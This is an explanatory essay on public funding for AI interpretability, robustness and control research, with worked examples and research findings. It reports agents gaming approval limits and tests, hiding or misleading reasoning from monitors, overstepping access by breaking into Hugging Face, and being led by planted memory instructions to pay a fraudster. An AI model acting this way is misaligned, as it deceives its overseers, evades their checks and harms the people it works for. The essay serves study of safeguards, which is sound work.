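# Government funding for AI interpretability, robustness and control research

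## What are interpretability, robustness and control research, and what do AI agents change?

Interpretability, adversarial robustness and control are three branches of research on artificial intelligence (AI). Interpretability researchers try to explain why an AI system behaves as it does. Robustness researchers try to keep a system working as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Control researchers try to keep a system's behaviour within human intent. Governments have begun to pay for all three. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for a single programme covering them, and that programme became AI Forge. Much of the urgency comes from the fact that companies now sell AI systems that work on a job for hours or days while nobody watches each step.

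### From model to agent

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a company sets by training the model on data. A language model takes in text and produces text. If a user asks it to pay an invoice, it can only write a description of doing so.

An AI agent is a model plus software that acts on the model's output. The software gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, which is an instruction like "open this attachment". The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which may save a note to memory before it chooses the next call. This loop repeats until the job is done or something stops it. *AI Forge*, a guide for university applicants published by DARPA, the US military's research agency, says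 this loop changes what researchers have to explain, from why a model produced a particular piece of text to why an agent took a whole sequence of actions.

Nobody needs to start the loop by hand. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, covers agents that are inactive most of the time. An incoming message or a timer starts the agent, which does a stretch of work, saves a record of what happened and stops until the next trigger. Any mistake in that record carries over to the next stretch of work.

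### The three lines of research and their neighbours

Interpretability researchers with access to a model's parameters can study the activity inside it. Without that access, they can treat the model as a black box, varying its inputs and recording its outputs. With either method, correlations are easier to find than causes. DARPA says many current methods only establish that some feature mattered to a decision, but operators need to know which mechanism produced the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress.

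Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone is trying to make it fail. A system that fails on one input in a million may be reliable enough for ordinary use, but not when an attacker is searching for that input. Attackers can also plant corrupted files in the training data so that the model misbehaves only in certain circumstances or, once the model is in use, hide instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read.

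Government documents use "control" broadly. DARPA, for example, applies it to any technique for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent, from specifying goals to correcting a system while it runs. Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even if the model cannot be trusted. DARPA's broad category includes some of this narrower work, since its plans for sandboxes (closed-off computing environments that limit what an agent can reach) require designers to assume that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. The following sections use "control" in the broad sense, because most public funding carries that label, and note where the narrow sense is meant.

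Alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. It can fail because the developers specified the wrong goal in training, or because the model learned something that worked in training but fails in a new situation. DARPA classifies both failures under control, so alignment and control overlap heavily in government budgets. In the narrow sense of the terms, alignment researchers work on the aims a system pursues, while control researchers plan for the case where that work has failed, or where nobody can tell whether it has.

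Capability testing is a separate activity that measures what a system can do, usually on tasks with known answers. A high score doesn't show why the system succeeded or whether it would hold up against an attacker. It may not even predict how the system behaves in ordinary use, because capable agents can show evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognise a test and behave accordingly. Control researchers still need tests as evidence for an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

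### One agent paying invoices

Suppose a building firm gives an always-on agent the goal of paying every valid supplier invoice by the due date. When an email arrives with an invoice attached, the agent plans the steps, opens the attachment, finds the matching purchase order, compares the amounts, looks up the supplier's bank account and schedules the payment. Then it saves a note that the invoice is settled.

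On 3 March a fraudster sends a document that looks like a routine statement from a timber supplier. The fraudster includes one line claiming that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent saves the number to memory. On 28 March a genuine timber invoice for £48,000 arrives. The agent handles the invoice correctly but sends the money to the saved account, which belongs to the fraudster.

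The firm first has to find out what happened. Every step on 28 March looks correct, and the mistake was made 25 days earlier in a different run. DARPA singles out this kind of failure, where the cause is an early interaction that is hard to trace afterwards. An investigator without access to the model's internals could replay the payment with individual memory entries deleted until the agent paid the right account. A researcher with that access could also investigate whether the model had treated the line about the new bank as information to check or as an instruction to follow. The firm could also ask the agent to explain itself, but its answer might be fluent and wrong.

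A robustness researcher would work on the document of 3 March, aiming for an agent that does not act on claims buried in an attachment merely because they are there. Testing the agent on one document proves little, because a defence has to withstand attackers who adapt to it. A fraudster whose first wording fails will try another, and can now have a second AI system write thousands of them.

Control in the narrow sense would have prevented the loss even if nobody understood its cause. The firm could have denied the agent permission to change bank details, or held the first payment to any new account until a person had phoned the supplier. Having a person approve every action would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so DARPA wants research on checks that get stricter as the stakes rise, where a person approves risky actions in advance and monitoring software reviews the rest later.

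Suppose instead that there is no fraudster. The firm requires human approval for payments above £10,000, and the agent, whose training rewarded it for clearing its queue, splits a £24,000 invoice into three payments of £8,000. Robustness research has little to offer here because there is no attack. This is an alignment failure, which interpretability research might reveal before the firm deploys the agent. A weekly spending limit for each supplier would catch the problem with or without a fraudster, which is the main attraction of control in the narrow sense, but somebody has to think of the limit first.

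### Why long tasks raise the standard

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. An agent that processes 50 invoices a week, at 20 steps per invoice, takes 1,000 steps a week.

| Reliability per step | All of 100 steps succeed | All of 1,000 steps succeed | All of 10,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | practically never |
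| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that makes an error once in a thousand steps finishes a week-long task of a thousand steps without one only about 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises that to about 90%, but making the task ten times longer brings it back down to about 37%.

Real agents differ from this model in two ways. First, they can recover from errors. If the agent, or some check around it, finds and repairs nine in ten errors before they do harm, the rate of lasting errors drops from one in 1,000 steps to one in 10,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. Such a check reduces lasting errors as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors. But this only works for errors that can be undone, and a bank transfer to a fraudster often can't be.

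The other is that errors are linked. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt were a coin toss, the agent would succeed every time or fail every time on only about 3% of tasks. These are repeated attempts at whole tasks rather than steps within one, but errors within a task probably also reflect an agent's particular weaknesses rather than chance.

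For a given average error rate, linked errors mean more faultless weeks than the table gives, because the errors are concentrated in fewer weeks. They also make some obvious remedies less effective. Running the agent again may repeat the mistake, and a second copy of the same model is a poor checker. A firm under attack is in the worst position, because a fraudster who finds one document that fools the agent can send it every week, and the average error rate is then a poor guide to how often the agent will fail.

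### How independently agents work in late 2026

The usual measure of AI agents' ability is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced using 170 tasks. METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, then finds the task length at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. The time horizon expresses task difficulty in human working time, and an agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

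By May 2026 the test was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks that November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays reporting by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figures are estimates, which makes the task lengths less certain than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the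 time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A 50% success rate would be useless for paying invoices. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, but there is the least evidence at the level of reliability needed for unsupervised work.

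Results from real work are more modest. OpenAI estimates that, between March and October 2026, agents' success rate without human help on research tasks delegated by its staff rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Part of the rise may be due to staff getting better at choosing what to delegate. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating from METR's benchmark overstates the length of tasks that agents can complete with 80% success. The extrapolated estimates are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than Google's figure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI,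 and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Models are particularly weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

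Companies are delegating work to agents anyway. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days, with people still setting the priorities. By October, according to The Rundown AI, each OpenAI researcher's agents were working an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. No researcher can read all of that work as it happens, so companies are replacing close supervision with sampling and automatic monitoring. These companies' agents have already caused serious trouble. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

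### What a research funder decides

A government that wants to fund this research must decide how much to spend, on which problems, through whom and on what terms. The amount depends partly on what companies would pay for anyway. Choosing problems is harder than picking one of the three lines of research. In the invoice agent example, the same money could fund models that resist planted instructions or checks that catch nine bad payments in ten, and the arithmetic alone is not enough to choose between them. The choice also goes out of date quickly, and DARPA plans to revise its list of problems every six months.

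The money can go to universities, companies, nonprofits or the government's own laboratories, and the funder can distribute it through another organization. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs AI Forge jointly with DARPA, has chosen university-led projects with a nonprofit as administrator. The terms cover what researchers must deliver and when, what they may publish, and what equipment and access come with the grant. A project may be impossible without the right equipment or access. The investigator replaying the timber payment needs the agent's records and a copy of the agent to run. The colleague who wants to see how the model handled the line about the new bank needs the model's parameters, and only the company that trained it may be able to provide them.

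## Why use public money when AI companies already pay for this research?

Frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models, already employ researchers in interpretability, robustness and control. They own the models and can pay more than any university. A government that adds money needs some reason to think that the companies will leave useful work undone, and that its grants will pay for that work rather than projects the companies would have funded anyway.

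### Knowledge that a company cannot keep

The usual economic argument for publicly funded research comes from two early papers, Richard Nelson's on basic research (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow gave three reasons why firms in a competitive market spend too little on research. First, research is risky, and fully insuring a firm against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed. Second, the firm keeps only part of the benefit, because others can copy a finding once they have seen it. Third, a finding costs almost nothing to share, so society gains most when everyone can use it for free, but then the discoverer can't sell it. Findings are also hard to sell because buyers can't judge them before seeing them and have no need to pay afterwards. Arrow expected the shortfall to be largest in basic research, which is mainly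 used as an input to other research.

Suppose a project would cost a company 10, earn it 6 and be worth 30 to society, including the company's 6. The company would lose 4, so it declines, and society misses a net gain of 20. A government could give the company a subsidy of slightly more than 4, which would make the project profitable, or pay a university the full 10 and require it to publish. The subsidy looks cheaper, but to set it correctly the government has to know how much the company expects to earn, and the company has an incentive to understate it.

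In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still agreed with most of his original paper, written almost half a century earlier, but thought it too simple to treat universities as a repair for "market failure". Universities have strengths of their own, including a habit of making findings public. Nelson also argued that technology advances fastest when many people try competing ideas, and he objected to patents that let one owner decide who may work with a scientific finding. Frontier companies have a similar power over research on their models because they decide who can inspect the parameters.

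### The price of one extra project

A grant achieves little if the project would have gone ahead anyway. Additionality is the research that happens only because of a grant. If a government makes ten grants of $1 million and four of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, it spends $10 million on six additional projects, or about $1.67 million each.

If each grant is *G* and a share *s* of the funded projects would have happened anyway, each extra project costs *G* / (1 − *s*). With $1 million grants, that is $5 million when *s* is 80% and $10 million when it is 90%. A funder that moves from a field where companies would have done 80% of the work to one where they would have done 40% therefore gets three times as many extra projects for its money.

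Public funding can be worthwhile even if many of the projects it supports would have gone ahead anyway. If each project costs 10 and is worth 30, a government that covers the whole cost breaks even when two thirds of them would have happened without its money. This calculation slightly understates the value of the funding because it counts the unnecessary grants as pure waste, although some recipients will spend the money they save on other research.

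### What companies have reason to fund

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) says that companies benefit from safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. The maker of the invoice agent also has a commercial reason to stop it from sending £48,000 to a fraudster, because the customer would notice the loss.

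The commercial motive is weaker for several other kinds of work:

- Negative results. A company that publishes a failed defence mostly saves its rivals from trying it.
- Shared tests. One company bears the cost, and customers can then use the test to choose a competitor.
- Methods for rivals' models. A company has little reason to adapt its interpretability tools to systems that it doesn't sell.
- Rare disasters. The harm may fall largely on people who are neither customers nor shareholders, and it may never happen while the current managers are in charge.
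- Independent checking. A company can't supply this for its own models, however much it spends.

Published research partly fits this picture. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback, 24% about interpreting models' internal workings and 13% about robustness. One paper was about deliberately building misaligned models to study, and none were about risks from interactions between AI systems or about control in the narrow sense. Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to progress slowly without outside money: misaligned test models, interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design, for example with mathematical proofs of how they will behave. They left narrow control off that list, even though it had no papers, because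 a low count alone doesn't show that companies will neglect an area. The counts are more than two years old and exclude unpublished work.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger sample of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published by five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medicine and finance. The universities' share was only 6%, so the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, because companies hold the records of how people use their systems and how those systems fail, and outsiders rarely see them. Grants would probably not change much unless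 the researchers could also see those records.

DARPA gave the same explanation for AI Forge in June 2026, saying that many of the most important AI problems for national security remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. Any agency launching a programme could be expected to say this, but DARPA settled its list of problems in meetings that included the frontier AI companies.

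### What companies and donors spend

Every estimate of spending depends on what counts as safety research. An engineer who stops a coding agent from deleting files may be doing robustness research and ordinary product work at the same time.

Company spending is especially hard to measure, and public estimates rely on counting people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated in March that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be around 300 people. If we assume each costs $2 million a year in pay and computing power, the total is $600 million a year. The biggest technology firms are on track to spend $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures in Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026). That is about a thousand times as much, though the two figures measure different things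 because much of the $700 billion buys data centres.

Donations are easier to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, estimates giving by Longview, which advises large donors, from a running total on Longview's website. That total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the half-year increase gives about $354 million for 2026, compared with a little over $60 million in 2025. The bulletin also lists $100 million that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate this year and $20–40 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The three figures add up to roughly $480 million, but they include plans as well as payments, may cover policy work and other causes, and could include some money twice.

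That sum leaves out Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has directed more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014, according to Ohio State University's *Schmidt Sciences & Coefficient Giving*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only Coefficient Giving's published grants, because outsiders don't know how much it gives to AI safety without announcing it.

Grants to AI safety nonprofits have grown quickly. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before to work on alignment. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). FAR.AI, an established nonprofit in the same field, secured a little over $30 million from several funders in all of 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million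 in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

The nonprofit Resolution will receive $108 million initially and another $52 million depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical alignment research, run small and medium-sized experiments, and give a little of the money to other researchers. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmed grant. Resolution will pay well above university salaries but won't match the equity that frontier AI companies give their staff.

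Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, spreads its money more widely. Its Science of Trustworthy AI programme invited proposals by May 2026 for one- to three-year grants in two tiers, one up to $1 million and the other from $1 million to $5 million or more (Oregon State University, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*). The programme covers why models learn the wrong goals, how to measure and correct this, and how people can oversee systems whose work they can't check directly. Schmidt Sciences ran a separate interpretability call at the same time, offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models.

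The assumed $600 million from companies, the $480 million from donors and an allowance for Coefficient Giving add up to more than $1 billion for the whole field in 2026, excluding government money. The true figure could easily be half or double that.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks the right amount is far higher. US regulators generally value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of one death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of US output per person. Jones concludes from this that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year, on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, according to Gilson (2026). Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending was slightly above 8% of GDP. But in about a third of them it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it. Jones's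 estimate supports taking the risk seriously, but it gives a research funder little help in setting a budget, because it covers every way of reducing the risk and assumes that useful ways to spend the money exist.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Opponents of public funding can point out that companies have most of what the research needs. Industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and companies disclose least about the most capable ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Company research is also more influential. In the sample Strauss and colleagues collected, companies' papers on generative AI received about 78 citations each, compared with 22 for universities' papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any university in the sample. A professor with a public grant may spend three years on a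 small model and produce a method that fails on the systems people use.

Firms also pay for basic research more readily than the theory suggests. According to AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that established firms can treat it as a very long-term investment, and that they made some basic discoveries by accident while doing applied work. The Cato Institute (2020) disputes the history behind public funding. In its account, the British and US governments started paying for research because of war, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the US wartime research effort, then argued for continuing the funding in peacetime because he feared losing the scientists he had recruited.

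Private donors strengthen the case against public funding. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. According to the post, too few people can vet the projects, and a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If money is no longer the constraint, a government programme could compete with donors for the same applicants.

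I think these arguments work best against public money for research that improves a company's own product, and less well against funding work that companies have little reason to do. Some of that work doesn't need a frontier model. Delaney and colleagues considered interpretability well suited to universities because researchers can improve the methods on smaller models. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of the biochemist Terence Kealey's book against state funding of science, accepts part of his case. But it points to US agriculture, where public research brought enormous benefits, and to drug companies that rely on publicly funded biology.

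Much of the expected philanthropic money also depends on AI companies' success. Resolution expects new funds from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors enriched by Anthropic's stock market listing. Those funds would shrink if AI shares fell, and some donors will own part of the companies that the research might criticize. According to Manifund, a funding platform that keeps an updated version of the bulletin, Coefficient Giving has passed some equity to a malaria charity to keep its AI policy grants independent of any financial interest.

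### Does public money crowd out private money?

Crowding out happens when public money replaces private money that someone would have spent anyway. It is hard to measure because governments often support industries that were about to grow regardless. To avoid this problem, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2023), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, used changes in military research budgets, which depend more on wars, elections and terrorist attacks than on the prospects of any one industry. They compared industries across OECD countries, and also French firms. A 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry led companies in that industry to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%, an effect economists call crowding in.

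The 2019 working paper *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* estimates that about $3.0 billion of military research in US aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research. The paper cautions that this doesn't make military research the best way to encourage innovation, since it didn't compare military research with other policies.

Studies of subsidies to individual firms are less encouraging. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 of them and corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. On average, subsidized firms neither cut their own research spending nor raised it much, so a dollar of subsidy bought roughly a dollar of extra research. Individual estimates vary a lot. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, existing reviews class 40–45% of them as showing either no extra private research or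 some crowding out.

None of this evidence is about AI safety, so a funder has to judge which conditions apply there. Moretti and colleagues expect crowding out when specialists are scarce, because a grant then moves people from one employer to another. This is a real risk in AI safety, which has few experienced researchers. They expect crowding in when public money covers a large fixed cost, when findings help other firms, or when firms are short of cash. Frontier companies are not short of cash. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

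The other two conditions could hold for a shared testing facility or an openly published method. A programme that trains new researchers and produces such facilities and methods should therefore add more than one that pays existing specialists to change jobs. Giving the money to universities also prevents a company from taking a subsidy for work it had already planned, though the company might still drop a project if it sees a university doing the same work.

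### Fears inside the companies

Companies' incentives matter most when safety would reduce their sales. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources contributed to the Axios report, published on 24 November. They described models that are difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, including some that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

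In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training, that it may hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and fear of what executives might do isn't evidence that they have done it. So far the companies have kept the models in question off the market, at some cost to themselves. The report suggests that they have an unusually strong motive to pay for control research, because they can't sell a model they can't control. The company's return on such a project in the earlier arithmetic may now be well above 6.

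But that motive has limits. Staff at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A company that earned enough from using a model in its own research would feel less pressure from customers to make the model safe, and outsiders would see even less of it. Competition also weakens the motive. Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company reasons that its rivals will race ahead whatever it does, so it may as well race too. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reads Anthropic's filing as ruling out slowing down on its own and playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Some of that is to be expected in a prospectus, which is written to reassure investors, but once the company is listed, it has an incentive to satisfy those investors.

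### Making developers pay

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to reduce a risk that private companies create. Subsidized safety research also makes it cheaper to build dangerous systems. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, with the proceeds going to safety research. A levy of 0.1% on the $700 billion that the largest firms are spending on AI this year could raise $700 million, more than the three philanthropic figures combined.

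A government could finance an independent research programme with a levy, so that AI companies pay for the research but don't choose the projects. Deciding what to tax is difficult. A tax on chips would also fall on hospitals that use them to read scans, and companies could avoid it by renting computing power in another country. A levy on frontier companies alone would be better targeted, but legislators would have to define which companies qualify and keep the definition current.

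Governments could instead impose a legal duty, such as requiring a company to present an assurance case before it deploys a powerful agent. The company would then have to fund any research the case needed. This fits the principle that the developer should pay, and it would probably do more than a grant to get known safeguards into use. But the company would look for the cheapest evidence about its own model that satisfied the regulator, and would have little reason to publish it. The regulator would also need its own experts to judge the evidence, and their research would need funding.

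Some companies already contribute voluntarily. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the backers of its Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. Such contributions bring in money, and sometimes computing power, without new legislation. But each company decides how much to give and can stop after a result it dislikes, whereas a levy would require it to keep paying.

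## Which interpretability problems are most pressing?

About a quarter of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about models' internal workings, so companies do not neglect interpretability as a whole. Which parts of it need public money depends on what existing methods can do and where they fail.

Most of these methods start from a model's activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. These lists are the activations, and they contain the results of the model's computation so far, but a person can't tell what the numbers mean by looking at them.

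### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one thing in a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects passages in which the model lies and passages in which it is honest, and records the activations *h* at one layer for each. The researcher then uses a standard fitting procedure to find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score *w* · *h* + *b* high for the lies and low for the honest passages. Scoring new text takes almost no compute, so a company could run a probe on every step an agent takes.

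A probe trained on honest and deceptive examples learns whatever separates the two sets, which may not be deception. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, warns of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions of lying. Such a detector would do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically.

Rare events cause a separate problem, because most of a probe's alarms can be false even when it catches most deceptive actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them deceptive, and a probe catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest actions. The company gets about 10,000 alarms a day, and nine of them are real.

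A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a feature's direction, which stays fixed after training, and each *f* is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and also penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

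In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such features to investigate why Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored its tools. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. A feature for "ends with 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output. The model had worked out the answer in advance and gave its own result more weight, which is a satisfying explanation but covers only one answer to one sum.

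Sparse autoencoders have disappointed some of the researchers who worked on them most. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on the technique, mainly trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Some error always remained, and nobody knew how small it had to be for the features to be trustworthy. The team had also expected probes built from these features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers the technique useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

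A more basic worry is that interpretability methods can produce false discoveries. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because they had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that AI researchers have the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. If a researcher checks 10,000 meaningless features with a test that each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about 100 will pass. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

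### Changing the internal state

Researchers can get better evidence by changing an activation and watching what happens. A common method is to run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. Researchers then add the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations during a new run, or subtract it. They use a random vector of the same size as a control, since any disturbance might change the behaviour.

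The best-known use of this method was in a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The vector came from a single pair of prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoders did.

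The 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the true rate. The vector only partly suppressed the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. But steering can also have side effects, which may have caused some of the bad behaviour. Other causal tests can understate the importance of a part of the model, because when a researcher disables it, other parts sometimes compensate.

### Translating activity into text

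Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. The method uses two further copies of a model to turn its activations into ordinary sentences. One copy writes a description *z* of an activation *h*, and the other uses only the description to produce a rebuilt activation *ĥ*. Training adjusts both copies to minimize the average squared difference ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the same information. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect, the trained systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

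Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor then had to find the motivation without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with the translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts, even though the researchers had deliberately made the model behave oddly.

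The translations also suggest that models notice tests without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. No one can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked the measure indirectly by rewriting the tests to look more realistic. The rate fell, as expected if the measure tracks awareness.

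In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description translated from the model's activations, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers much more often than steering with a random vector, so the translation had captured something that influenced the answer. A similar attempt to change the planned rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

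The main weakness is that the descriptions often make false statements about the text, and more training did not reduce the rate. They tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, so the description of a passage about a dynasty might mention a king who isn't in the text. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but a claim about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. The method also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation. At 300 tokens each, translating every activation at one layer of a 100,000-token agent log would mean generating 30 million tokens.

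Methods for translating a model's internal states into words give less detail when they need less compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that uses a single linear calculation at each intermediate layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. In preliminary results, it reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

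### Leading teams have changed their aims

For years, the most ambitious goal in interpretability was to reverse-engineer a whole network, describing every component and how the components work together. The two best-known corporate teams have now moved away from that goal.

Google DeepMind's team said it changed direction because it was disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Most existing methods worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, agents and long chains of reasoning. The team now chooses a concrete task that would show real progress, such as extracting a hidden goal from a model, and tries the simplest methods first. It wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values work that would be useful in two to five.

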